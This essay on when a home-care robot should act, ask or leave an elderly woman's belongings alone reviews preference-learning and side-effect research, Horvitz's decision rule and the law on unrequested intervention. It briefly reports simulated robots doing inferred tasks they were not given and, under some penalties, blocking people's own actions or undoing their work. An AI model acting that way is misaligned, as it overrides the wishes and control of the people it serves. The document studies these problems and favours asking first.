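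Ruth would also have less help at home than in a laboratory, where a researcher would find a moved object for her in seconds. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) notes that private homes have no formal staff on site and that carers' visits are often far apart. If a robot moved something important on Friday evening, she might have nobody to help her look for it until Monday.

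Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that people be able to review, pause and reset how a robot adapts to them, such as how close it comes and when it gives prompts. The same controls would be useful when a robot moves someone's belongings, although resetting a number is much easier than remembering where many objects used to be.

A better study would make the same small changes in many homes and vary only how the robot handled them. In some homes it would ask first, in others it would make the change and report it, and in others it would say nothing unless the person asked. The study would have to begin with things that hardly matter, such as magazines and cushions, since no ethics committee should approve moving a participant's heart tablets without telling them. Participants would need to agree in advance that the robot might move such things, so even the silent changes would surprise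 them less than they would in ordinary life.

The researchers should also watch what people do, because someone who has been lent an expensive robot may be too polite to complain about it. If Ruth says the cushion looks lovely on the other chair but moves it back every evening after the robot has gone to its charger, they should conclude that she prefers it where it was.

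## How well robots predict which changes are wanted

A robot that moved Ruth's things without asking would have to predict which moves she wanted. Researchers have developed three approaches. The robot could learn from examples of where she keeps things, infer her wishes from the state of her rooms, or try to avoid changes that are hard to reverse. Each approach could go wrong with the medicine bottles beside her kettle.

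### Learning from examples

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, built a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them where a particular person keeps them. The person first types a few examples, such as yellow shirts going in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, turns these into a general rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then applies the rule to new objects, so a beige shirt goes in the drawer. In outline:

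rule = summary of the person's examples

place for a new object = the rule applied to that object

The robot drives to the nearest object, takes a close-up picture, matches the object to a category in the rule, and puts it away. It repeats this until it finds nothing left on the floor.

A language model predicts where a person wants objects put much more accurately when it first writes a rule based on examples of that person's choices. In a test with 96 written scenarios, the model chose the right place for 91.2 percent of new objects when it wrote the rule first, 78.5 percent when it went straight from the examples to the new objects, and 45.6 percent when it had no examples and relied on common sense. Its common-sense choices were reasonable, but they often weren't what that person wanted. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, but even a perfect one couldn't tell from common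 sense alone that Ruth keeps her tablets by the kettle.

The real robot put away 85 percent of 240 objects correctly. In half of its failures, the overhead camera never located the object. Ruth would probably prefer this sort of failure, because the object would still be where she left it.

Some of the model's summaries lost important details. For example, it might reduce "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" to "drawers." The same mistake would be dangerous in Ruth's kitchen. If the model summarized her examples of bottles to the left and right of the kettle as "medicine goes beside the kettle," the rule would sound right but lose her record of which tablets she had taken.

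The robot also doesn't check whether an object needs to move at all. Wu and colleagues define the task as moving every object on the floor to its proper place, so Ruth would have to remember to tell it about the doorstop.

Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, tried to identify misplaced objects with the sort of arithmetic that websites use to recommend films. Their program describes each person, and each possible place for an object, with a short list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists together, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

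predicted rating = person's numbers · placement's numbers

The program fits numbers to the ratings people have already given, then uses them to predict the missing ratings. The robot treats an object as misplaced if its current location isn't among the ten most likely for that person.

This allows for some differences in taste. Of two people whose preferences the researchers sampled, one wanted a mug on the kitchen counter and the other on a living-room table. But the fewer ratings Ruth has given, the more the robot has to rely on people who seem similar to her, so it is most likely to get her most personal arrangements wrong. If few of those people keep biscuits on a high shelf, for example, it may decide that hers are in the wrong place and put them back within reach.

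Since 2025, some researchers have moved toward robots that learn from daily life instead of typed examples. Patel and Chernova cite a 2025 user study in which people preferred robots that learned their habits by observation to robots that needed constant instruction. They also describe newer methods that learn from spoken feedback or estimate how long an object tends to stay in one place and where it returns.

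### Inferring wishes from the state of a room

A robot may be able to learn something about what Ruth wants before it has seen her do anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives.

In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. A vase is in the way, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot should go around it.

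To turn this into a calculation, the robot considers different wishes that Alice might have. For each one, it simulates all the ways she could have behaved before it arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that would have left the room as it is now:

P(room as found | wishes) = sum of P(past | wishes) over every past that leads to this room

It then picks the wishes that make the room most likely. The calculation assumes that Alice nearly always takes the better action when it matters a lot, and acts almost at random when it matters little. Finally, the robot combines what it has inferred with what she asked for:

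final goal = inferred wishes + λ × stated task

The number λ sets how much weight the stated task gets.

Shah and colleagues tested this in very simple simulated grid worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase. In another, it noticed apples in a basket and began picking more without being told to. The researchers weren't sure this was desirable, since a robot might do the job it had inferred instead of the one Alice had given it.

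The method failed when the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence of her wishes, because she would not have broken it whether she cared about it or not. The robot's route led through the vase, so the robot broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered more routes she might have taken and avoided the vase.

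A similar failure could easily happen in a home, because a robot doesn't move like the person it helps. If Ruth has an ornament on a shelf she can't reach, a robot can't infer how she feels about it from her never having broken it. A tall robot dusting the shelf could break the ornament before learning that it was her mother's.

An example with invented numbers shows when finding an object in its usual place is good evidence that its owner wants it there. Suppose Ruth picks up her bottles every morning, and the robot initially assigns a 50 percent probability to her caring where they stand. If she cares, there is a 95 percent chance that she puts them back beside the kettle, and if she doesn't, the chance is 20 percent. Finding them there raises the probability that she cares from 50 to 83 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)).

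Suppose there is also a jar that nobody touches. It has a 95 percent chance of still being in its place if Ruth cares about it and a 90 percent chance if she has forgotten it. Finding it there raises the probability that she cares only from 50 to 51 percent. Unlike an object Ruth keeps putting back, which teaches the robot a lot, an untouched object gives it almost no evidence, even if she cares about it, as she does about the torch she keeps for power cuts.

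The robot also needs to know how long the person has been arranging the room. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice is keen on apples if she has just arrived, but that she doesn't much care about them if she has had all day. Shah and colleagues found that a robot that overestimated this time still tended to work out what to avoid, but became worse at working out what to do.

The method also assumes Alice shaped the room herself, which is a more serious problem for home care. Frail people often can't move things that annoy them, and other people leave things in their homes. A robot that looked only at Beatrice's hall could conclude that she wanted her care worker's bicycle there, because it had stayed for so long. Shah and colleagues suggest later work could treat a room as the product of several people with different goals.

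*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to more complex simulations of moving bodies. The program learned to work backward from what it observed to what somebody must have done, so it no longer had to consider every possible past. It could reproduce a particular skill from a single moment of it. This was an impressive technical advance, but copying a movement falls far short of understanding why Ruth keeps an empty packet on the counter.

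The robot usually infers that the person wants things left alone, because it assumes that the current state is roughly what they want. This inference can conflict with a task that requires change. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell the person about such a conflict and ask what they want, instead of settling it with a formula.

### Penalising side effects

A robot could also do without any theory of Ruth's wishes and simply try not to disrupt much while it works. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at each step:

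score = task reward − β × distance from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with the current one, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot will walk around a vase rather than break it, because the detour is short. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't make one any other way.

Choosing the baseline is hard. If it is the state of the world when the robot started, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. The robot takes the dish off the belt because nobody could restore the original state once the customer ate the sushi. For the same reason, a robot in Ruth's kitchen might try to stop her from eating her lunch.

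Comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had never acted solves this problem, but it can give the robot a reason to undo its own useful work. Suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the robot therefore has a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by looking ahead for delayed effects.

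The robot also needs a way to measure distance. A simple measure asks whether it could get back to the baseline, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead asks how many possible states the robot has made harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the robot can get from state x to state s. Suppose the robot's model has 100 possible states of Ruth's hall, 60 of which include the rug. If the robot throws the rug away, it can no longer reach those 60, and the penalty is 0.6. If it rolls the rug up and can unroll it again, the penalty is 0 in the version of the measure that ignores how long it takes to return to those states.

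Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a broader measure, called attainable utility, which looks at goals instead of states. As Krakovna and colleagues define it:

penalty = average over goals g of |V(baseline, g) − V(now, g)|

V is the best score the robot could achieve on a goal from a given state. The goals can be arbitrary, because the aim is to preserve the robot's ability to do many different things, whatever Ruth turns out to want. This measure penalises gains in V as well as losses, so a robot that cleared a blocked hall would be penalised for making many goals easier to achieve.

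Neither measure would do much to protect Ruth's bottles. A robot that slides a bottle from the right of the kettle to the left can slide it back in a second, so the penalty is tiny or zero. But Ruth may now take a second dose because she can no longer tell that she has taken the first. The formulas miss this harm because they measure only what the robot can still do. A designer could add Ruth's knowledge to the description of each state, but would first have to know that the position of the bottles meant something to her.

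Shah and colleagues compared their method with an early version of the relative reachability penalty, and each failed in a case the other handled. The penalty protected the faraway vase that their robot broke, but it discouraged a robot from putting a battery into a toy train before the train ran down. Their robot saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep going. So the penalty might protect Ruth's ornament but let her hearing aid run out of power.

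This work hasn't settled the problem for household robots. In 2026, Patel and Chernova wrote that methods for planning a robot's help still needed several abilities, including telling reversible actions from irreversible or wasteful ones.

### When nobody has given the robot a goal

Patel and Chernova's scale for how much a robot must work out has three levels:

- **Level 0, reactive assistance:** The robot knows what the person wants and how they will go about it. This is realistic only in rigid settings such as factories.
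- **Level 1, collaborative assistance:** The robot knows the goal but not the person's way of reaching it. If Ruth is laying the table, it may have to learn whether she starts with the plates or the cutlery.
- **Level 2, unprompted assistance:** The robot knows neither, and has to infer from past behaviour what would help.

A robot that decides by itself to clear Ruth's counter is at level 2. Patel and Chernova write the net value of having it there, compared with having no robot, as:

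net value = ΔV − ΔC

ΔV is the change in the value of the goals that the person achieves. ΔC is the change in the total cost of everyone's actions, and most of that cost is the person's effort. If the robot waters a plant that Ruth would have forgotten, ΔV goes up. ΔC goes down if the robot brings her a cup she would have fetched anyway, and goes up if it puts her tablets in the wrong cupboard, because she has to look for them.

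They used this idea to test two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK. Both learn a household's routine from a record of which objects people moved and when, then predict the next moves and make them. The records covered several weeks in three simulated households and were based on routines that people had described online.

Researchers had previously tested these methods offline, by comparing the robot's predictions with a fixed record. In such a test, mistakes don't carry over to the next prediction. If the robot predicts that a cereal bowl will go to the sink when it actually goes to the table, the robot loses a point, but the bowl is on the table for its next prediction. In a home, a robot acting on that prediction would have moved the bowl to the sink, and its next prediction would have to start from there.

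Patel and Chernova therefore ran a closed-loop test, in which the robot's moves changed the simulated home and a language model playing the user responded to them. The model received a list of what had happened that day and what the user planned to move in the next two hours. When the robot made a move the user hadn't planned, the model could accept the move, undo it, or redirect the object to where the user needed it.

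Both methods did far worse in the closed loop than offline. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if most of the robot's moves are right and it makes most of the moves that would have helped. SLaTe-PRO's score fell from 0.634 to 0.216, and STREAK's fell from 0.677 to 0.002.

One reason is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. A misplaced bowl creates a situation that wasn't in the robot's training data, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong. In Patel and Chernova's simplified model, each error raises the chance of another by a fixed amount. If a robot starts with a 10 percent error rate and each error adds one percentage point, its error rate will reach 100 percent after 90 errors.

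People also change their plans when they get help. Patel and Chernova imagine somebody who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make an omelette, but a robot that has learned only the old routine would not be able to help with it.

### A robot that learns from being corrected

Patel and Chernova built their own method, GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), to cope with these reactions. A language model first groups the recorded movements into activities, such as having cereal for breakfast, and GAP learns the usual order of moves in each. It then estimates which activity is under way and which is likely to come next. Finally, it chooses moves the person will probably need soon and avoids repeating one they have just rejected.

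The table shows how the methods did when a language model played the user. "Net actions saved" is the number of moves the robot spared the user, minus the number the user made to undo its work. A "perturbed" action is one the user still had to make, but from wherever the robot had left the object. Both are percentages of the moves the user would have made without a robot. The last column divides net actions saved by perturbed actions, which gives the extra effort each perturbed action could require before the robot became a net burden.

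| Method | Net actions saved | Actions perturbed | Break-even extra cost, in ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 1.5 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.1 |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | None |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | None |
| Robot that knows the user's future moves | 44.4% | 8.2% | 5.4 |

The plain language model predicted what to move next from up to two weeks of the household's records. It added about 175 moves for every 100 the user would have made alone. But this result depended largely on whether the user could reject the robot's changes. When Patel and Chernova tried a scripted user who never put anything back and fetched each object from wherever the robot had left it, the same model seemed to save 19.5 percent of actions.

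The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a leading model of late 2026 might do much better. But GAP used GPT-4o mini to name activities and did far better than the model alone, so the method used with the model also matters.

GAP also learned from the user's corrections. When the researchers trained it only on the user's own moves and the robot moves that the user had accepted, it saved 14.3 percentage points less with the scripted user and perturbed 19.1 points more. A robot that forgot what Ruth rejected would lose some of its best information.

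But acting also makes some of the evidence less reliable. In another test, GAP watched without moving anything until the last five days, so it learned from a home arranged only by the user. It then saved 36.1 percent of the scripted user's actions, compared with 30.8 percent when it had been acting all along. Once a robot has rearranged Ruth's kitchen a few times, it can't reliably tell whether an object's position reflects her preferences or its own earlier guess. This is a good reason for a new robot to spend its first weeks just watching.

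### What one misplaced object can cost

One of the daily records that Patel and Chernova print, which has 68 moves, illustrates the break-even figure of 1.5. At GAP's rates, the robot would save the user about 12 of these moves and leave an object in an unexpected place about 8 times.

Suppose an ordinary move takes 20 seconds, so the robot saves four minutes. If each unexpected place adds 10 seconds, the user loses 80 seconds but still saves time overall. If each adds 40 seconds, the user loses more than five minutes and would be better off without the robot.

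Averages can also hide a rare but serious mistake. Ruth may not mind finding her bowl on the counter seven times if she can see it from the doorway. But if the eighth object is her tablets and she spends half an hour looking for them, she loses more time than the robot saves her in a week, and missing a dose could be worse than losing the time.

GAP was more accurate when it helped with the user's current activity than when it prepared for a future one. When a language model played the user, 62 percent of GAP's moves for current activities were right, and 53 percent of those for future activities. With the scripted user, the figures were 80 and 64 percent. About a quarter of GAP's moves for the language-model user were for future activities, so roughly four in ten of all its moves for that user were wrong.

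Predictions understandably get worse further ahead. If Ruth has taken out a bowl and a spoon, she probably wants the cereal, but she might want almost anything if all the robot knows is that it is Tuesday afternoon. A robot that only helped with what she was already doing would be right more often, and she would be there to see what it did. How sure a robot should be before it acts is a separate problem, but GAP could act on predictions that it rated only slightly more than 10 percent likely.

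These results have large limitations, most of which Patel and Chernova acknowledge. The three households were simulated, with no real participants. The researchers also assumed that every ordinary action took equal effort, so carrying a spoon to the table counted as much as dragging a chair across the room. And because the user's goals stayed almost the same with and without the robot, ΔV was close to zero throughout. The test could therefore measure whether a robot saved somebody work, but not whether it did something worthwhile that they would never have done themselves, such as taping down a rug to prevent a fall.

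The simulated user was also easygoing. Its instructions were to minimise its own effort, and to undo a move only if leaving the object there would be harmful or it had no foreseeable use for the object. In one example, it finds the remote control on the television stand and leaves it there because that is a fine spot. It could not put an object back just because it preferred the old spot or resented a robot touching it. Tage, who said good night to the little troll by his bed, would have reacted very differently if a robot had moved it.

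The real benefit could therefore be smaller than 17.7 percent, or larger if a robot helped people do things they had given up on. Patel and Chernova call for long-term studies of how people adapt to robots, which are also what the research with older people lacks most.

### What current models manage in a furnished room

The best language models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o mini, and researchers have begun to use them to direct robots. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao et al., 2026) tested them in 50 simulated room layouts based on a real home. In one task, the robot had to tidy a room using notes on where belongings went and how to sort the rubbish, but it had no list of what to move. Under the task description, objects already in the right place should stay undisturbed.

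This is much easier than what a robot would face at Ruth's, because someone has already written down where everything belongs. It is like giving the robot a very thorough version of her care notes.

The robots still did badly. They could earn partial credit, such as for picking up a cap without hanging it up. Among the programs that control the robot by writing code, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, earned 17.4 percent of the available points for tidying. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, earned 9.5 percent, and Google's Antigravity CLI, running Gemini 4 Argon, earned 6 percent. The best score was 20.7 percent, from a version of Codex that had spent ten rounds improving its own tools. Two models trained directly on robot movements scored below 2 percent.

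Most of the robots' problems were physical. The robots often got stuck on one object and kept trying until time ran out. Of the problems Mao and colleagues identified in the code-writing systems, 82.1 percent involved movements the robot couldn't make or didn't complete properly.

A separate test was meant to leave out the difficulty of handling objects. The robot had to explore the home and touch each object that needed attention, without picking it up. It could touch at most two more objects than the number of correct ones, so it couldn't just touch everything. The best system found 37.2 percent of the correct objects. When the robot instead had to choose the right object from several in view, such as an umbrella for someone who wanted to keep their shoulders dry, the best system succeeded 80 percent of the time. So some current systems are fairly good at working out which object suits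 a stated need, but much worse at exploring a home to find out what needs doing.

Mao and colleagues also ran some of the tests with a physical robot in the home they had copied for the simulation. Codex's average score across four household jobs, including tidying, fell from 8.7 percent in simulation to 6 percent with the physical robot. Its score for finding the objects that needed attention fell from 38.4 to 33.3 percent.

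Mao and colleagues don't report how often robots moved things they should have left alone, which is the number that matters most for Ruth. A robot can lose points for disturbing something it has already put in place, but one that tidied nothing and one that tidied three things while hiding her tablets could get similar scores. For now, robots' clumsiness gives her some protection, since a robot that can't pick up a bottle can't put it in the wrong cupboard. That protection will disappear as robots get better at handling objects, and a benchmark that counted needless moves would show whether their judgement was improving too.

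Tau Robotics already hires out humanoid robots in San Francisco to do chores that customers order. The robot doesn't have to decide whether a kitchen counter needs cleaning, but it does have to do something with whatever is on it. If Ruth hired one, she would be wise to tell it about the bottles before it started.

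## Choosing between acting, asking and leaving things alone

Suppose an assistant has watched Ruth's kitchen for a few weeks and thinks she would probably like the counter cleared. She is in the next room. The assistant can clear the counter, ask her, or leave it as it is. The best choice depends on how likely she is to want it cleared and on what happens if the guess is wrong.

### The expected-value rule

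In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz treated this choice as a calculation. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened their calendar and filled in an appointment. It had learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

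Horvitz scores each option by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The method is old, but Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, still presents it to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

Horvitz gives a separate value to every combination of what the program does and what the user wants. A simpler version needs only four numbers:

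- p is the probability that Ruth wants the change.
- B is the benefit to her if she wants it.
- L is the loss to her if she doesn't.
- q is what it costs her to answer a question.

The three options are then worth:

acting = pB − (1 − p)L

asking = pB − q

leaving things alone = 0

Asking avoids the loss because Ruth can say no, but it costs her q whatever she says.

In the counter example, one unit is the bother of answering a short question, so q = 1. Suppose clearing the counter benefits Ruth by 5 if she wants it clear and harms her by 20 if she doesn't, because she has to find everything again and may miss a tablet. These values are invented.

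| Chance that Ruth wants it | Acting | Asking | Leaving it alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Leave it |
| 0.50 | −7.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0 | Act |

Asking is better than leaving things alone when pB is greater than q, which here means p is above 1/5, or 0.2. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is smaller than q, which here means p is above 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. So the assistant should leave the counter alone when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act when p is above 0.95.

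If the assistant did not consider asking and compared clearing the counter only with doing nothing, it would clear the counter whenever p was above 0.8, which is much too low a threshold.

The benefit B has no effect on the upper threshold. Ruth would enjoy a clear counter just as much if the assistant asked first and she said yes, so her enjoyment is a good reason to ask her but no reason to skip the question.

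The best method in Patel and Chernova's simulated homes got about four moves in ten wrong. Under these values, a robot with that error rate should nearly always ask first.

### What moves the thresholds

The loss from a mistake, L, is larger when Ruth can't reverse the change. If the assistant planned to throw away whatever it cleared, L might be 200, and it should ask unless it was more than 99.5 percent sure. If it only wanted to straighten a pile of magazines, L might be 2, and it could act if it was more than 50 percent sure.

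The same change can also do more harm at one moment than at another. Horvitz points out that an unwanted service does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less on a large screen, where a new window covers less of their work. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the program should then act at a lower probability that they want the help.

When Ruth is out, the assistant can usually wait and ask her later. Suppose she is out until tomorrow, and the delay reduces the benefit of a clear counter from 5 to 4.5. Waiting to ask her is still the best choice when p is between about 0.22 and 0.93, so her absence hardly changes the decision.

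Waiting is a bad choice if the benefit of acting will be gone by the time the person gets home. Suppose Ruth has gone out and left a window open, and rain is blowing onto her photograph albums. Moving them might spare her a loss of 50 units, and if she wanted them there, putting them back would be 2 units of trouble. The assistant can't reach her, so it should move the albums if there is more than about a 4 percent chance that she would want it to.

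Repeated questions are harder to deal with. By the fifth question of the morning, answering might bother Ruth three times as much as before. With q = 3, the assistant should ask only when p is between 0.6 and 0.85. With q = 4, it should never ask, and it should clear the counter whenever p is above 0.8. An assistant that has pestered Ruth all morning would therefore be freer to act without asking her, which can't be right.

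The assistant would do better to save up its questions and ask them together. If Ruth can answer for ten objects at once, the burden of a question falls from 1 to 0.1 per object. If each object has the same B and L as before, asking is the best choice whenever p is between 0.02 and 0.995.

The assistant can also choose a better moment to speak. Horvitz recorded how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut timed its offers to match. Ruth would probably rather hear about the counter while she is drying the dishes than while she is counting tablets.

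If the user didn't answer, LookOut treated the silence as a no, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Assuming a no is safer when the person may not have heard the question.

Horvitz also recommends that a system do less when it is less certain. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the right week instead of guessing at an appointment. An assistant that isn't sure whether to rearrange the counter could wash the dirty cup and leave everything else where it is.

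The formula assumes that Ruth gives an honest answer. Suppose that when she doesn't want the counter cleared, she still says yes one time in ten to be polite. Asking then carries a tenth of the risk of acting:

asking = pB − 0.1(1 − p)L − q

With the original values, the assistant should now ask only above 0.43, instead of above 0.2. A polite question that is hard to refuse is therefore worth much less than one that gives Ruth a real choice.

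### Is Ruth's control over her home a price or a right?

At p = 0.96, the expected loss from clearing the counter is 0.8, and the loss from asking is 1. Under the rule, the assistant should clear the counter without asking Ruth, who is in the next room, because the expected saving is a fifth of the bother of answering. Many people would find that presumptuous even if the assistant's arithmetic were correct.

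Under the rule, the assistant weighs Ruth's control over her home against the expected benefits, and may override it if they are large enough. Someone who believes in rights would object that the counter is hers, and that this limits what other people may do however large the benefits are. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights of this sort "side constraints." They determine which actions are available before any benefits are weighed.

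A defender of the rule could answer that the sum left out a cost. Suppose it costs Ruth k when somebody bypasses her, even if she likes the result:

acting = pB − (1 − p)L − k

If k is at least as large as q, acting is no better than asking, even when the assistant is certain that Ruth wants the change. A small k can be enough, because Ruth only has to mind being bypassed as much as she minds answering a short question, and plenty of people do.

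This reply is reasonable, but it depends on Ruth finding out. If a robot sorts a box of old letters that she will never open again, she won't feel bypassed, so k is zero and the robot may go ahead. Someone who believes in rights can still object that the letters were hers. The assistant also estimates k itself, even though it is the one proposing to act.

But a right to control one's home can't mean that others must ask about everything. Nobody wants a carer to ask before lifting a mug to wipe under it, or to let their albums get soaked for lack of permission to move them. People who treat this right as a constraint must still decide what Ruth has already agreed to and how much danger justifies an exception. Both decisions require estimating what she wants and what is at stake.

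The most sensible approach is to use both. If Ruth can answer, the assistant shouldn't make a change that matters to her without asking, however high p is. The calculation still helps the assistant decide whether a question is worth her time and what to do when she can't be reached.

A question may also be worth something to Ruth in itself, because it shows that she is in charge of her kitchen. If that is worth 0.5 to her, the net burden of a question falls to 0.5, and the assistant should ask between 0.1 and 0.975. But if each question were worth more to her than the burden it imposed, the assistant should ask about everything, even changes she would obviously hate, which would be absurd. A question about her medicine may show respect in a way that a tenth question about teaspoons doesn't. The nursing-home experiments make it plausible that control is good for people, but we can't use them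 to work out what one question is worth.

The answer is more clearly useful for later decisions. If the carer asks about the bottles and Ruth explains her system, nobody needs to ask about them next week. The formula covers one decision at a time, so it undervalues a first question, which may settle many later cases, and overvalues a repeated one.

### When the assistant is too sure of itself

Horvitz's list of problems with such programs begins with poor guesses about users' goals. The rule can only be as good as the estimate of p, and overestimating p has very different consequences from underestimating it.

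Suppose a robot clears the counter because it estimates a 97 percent chance that Ruth wants this, but the true chance is 80 percent. Acting is then worth 0 on average, and asking would have been worth 3. If the robot instead estimates 80 percent when the true chance is 97, it asks an unnecessary question and gets 3.85 instead of 4.25. Overconfidence leaves Ruth worse off by 3 and underconfidence by 0.4, so a robot that is unsure of its estimates should round them down.

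A less obvious reason to round down is that the robot acts only when its estimate is very high, and some estimates are very high because they are wrong. Overestimates will therefore be more common among the cases in which it acts than among all cases, even if its estimates are accurate on average.

Designers could test a robot's confidence before relying on it. In manual mode, LookOut took no action by itself but could display a red check mark whenever it would have acted. The user could move the cursor over the icon to see what LookOut would have done. A household robot could similarly spend its first weeks showing Ruth which objects it would have moved, and she could tell it when it was wrong.

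This takes a lot of evidence. A robot that is right 95 percent of the time has almost a 36 percent chance of getting 20 predictions in a row right, so a perfect score on 20 proves little. The chance of a perfect score doesn't fall below 5 percent until the robot has made 59 predictions. A robot could collect that many examples for dirty cups in a month or two. It will probably never collect that many for a decision as rare and serious as where to put Ruth's heart tablets, so it should keep asking about those.

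### What the law requires of people who step in

Legal systems descended from Roman law have a doctrine, called negotiorum gestio, for deciding when someone may manage another person's affairs without a mandate. According to Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another’s Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, one of the core Roman cases was repairing a dilapidated house. The person who stepped in had to account for their actions and pay for any damage their bad management caused. Later, they could also claim their expenses from the owner.

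Some economists interpret the doctrine as a "hypothetical contract," the agreement the two people would have made if reaching one had been practical. This is close to the expected-value rule with a very large q. But Jansen notes that such interpretations have always confined the doctrine to preventing harm, because nobody has to tolerate interventions that are "merely useful." The doctrine would therefore cover saving the albums from the rain but not clearing the counter, even if Ruth would probably like it cleared.

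The written legal tests differ by jurisdiction. The French Civil Code covers someone who knowingly and usefully manages another person's affairs without that person's knowledge or opposition. Louisiana, an American state with a civil-law tradition, puts more weight on what the owner would think. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 2292. Management of affairs; definition* (2025) requires the person to act to protect the owner's interests and to reasonably believe that an owner who knew the circumstances would approve.

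The Louisiana doctrine also bars the person from acting in their own interest or against the owner's actual or presumed intention, according to a court's summary quoted in *Gestio Scenario* on the legal blog 600 Camp. A carer who clears Ruth's counter to make it easier to clean would fail that test, even if they believed she wouldn't mind.

The clearest rule about asking is in *Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR)* (von Bar, Clive and Schulte-Nölke, 2009), a model code that academics wrote for Europe and that is not law. It requires a person who intervenes to benefit someone else to have a reasonable ground for acting. The person intervening doesn't have one if they had a reasonable opportunity to discover the other person's wishes and didn't take it, or if they knew, or should have known, that the other person would object.

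With Ruth in the next room, an assistant would therefore have no reasonable ground for clearing the counter, whether p was 0.5 or 0.99. The draft would cover the intervention if she approved promptly afterward, but anyone who counts on this is risking her belongings. Under the draft, someone who has already intervened should also inform the other person as far as is possible and reasonable, and seek consent before doing more. Someone who had moved the albums out of the rain should therefore ring Ruth before reorganising the bookcase.

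This part of the draft builds on principles that a European study group published in 2006. The principles treat rescue as the typical case, and Jansen thought they neither described European law fairly nor proposed a convincing change to it. For deciding whether to touch Ruth's things, though, a rule designed around rescues is arguably an advantage, because it makes intervention the exception.

The common law, which England and most American states use, has no general doctrine of this kind. Its courts are suspicious of the "officious intermeddler," who provides a benefit that nobody requested and then wants payment. In 2012, the Eleventh Circuit, an American federal appeals court, quoted the traditional rule that someone who confers a benefit unasked, and not by mistake or under coercion, can't recover its value unless the action was necessary to protect the other person or a third party.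 A Florida appeals court later applied a newer statement of the same principle, under which there is generally no liability for "an unrequested benefit voluntarily conferred" (Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2024).

Under American law, if a neighbour repaints Ruth's kitchen while she is in hospital, she owes the neighbour nothing, however nice it looks. If the neighbour pays a plumber to stop a flood, the neighbour has a much stronger claim to be repaid. These rules settle who pays, so they don't directly determine whether the neighbour was allowed to go in. But they discourage people from improving other people's property and sending them the bill.

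Despite these differences, several conditions recur.

| Condition for stepping in | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The owner has not objected and probably would not | German, French and Louisiana rules; European draft |
| There is no reasonable chance to ask first | European draft; German rules, unless waiting is dangerous |
| The act protects the owner from harm | Louisiana rules; the American exception for necessary acts |
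| The person acts for the owner's benefit rather than their own | Louisiana rules; European draft |

The albums meet all four conditions. The counter fails the second while Ruth is at home, and probably fails the third. The hall rug fails the first if Ruth has said she wants it there.

A paid carer usually acts under a contract, and the European draft's rules on intervention exclude actions taken under one. The contract and the employer's instructions come first. The four conditions are still a good guide, and they are easier to use in a kitchen than a formula is, because a carer can go through them in a few seconds without inventing a value for L.

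### Standing permission

Ruth can avoid most of these questions by answering them in advance. Suppose a conversation about routine tidying bothers her as much as ten short questions. If it settles 200 later cases, the bother per case is 0.05 times that of a short question.

Standing permission also answers the rights objection, which a high estimate of p can't do. An assistant that is 99 percent sure Ruth wants her newspapers moved is still guessing about her wishes, but if she has told it to move them, it is doing what she decided.

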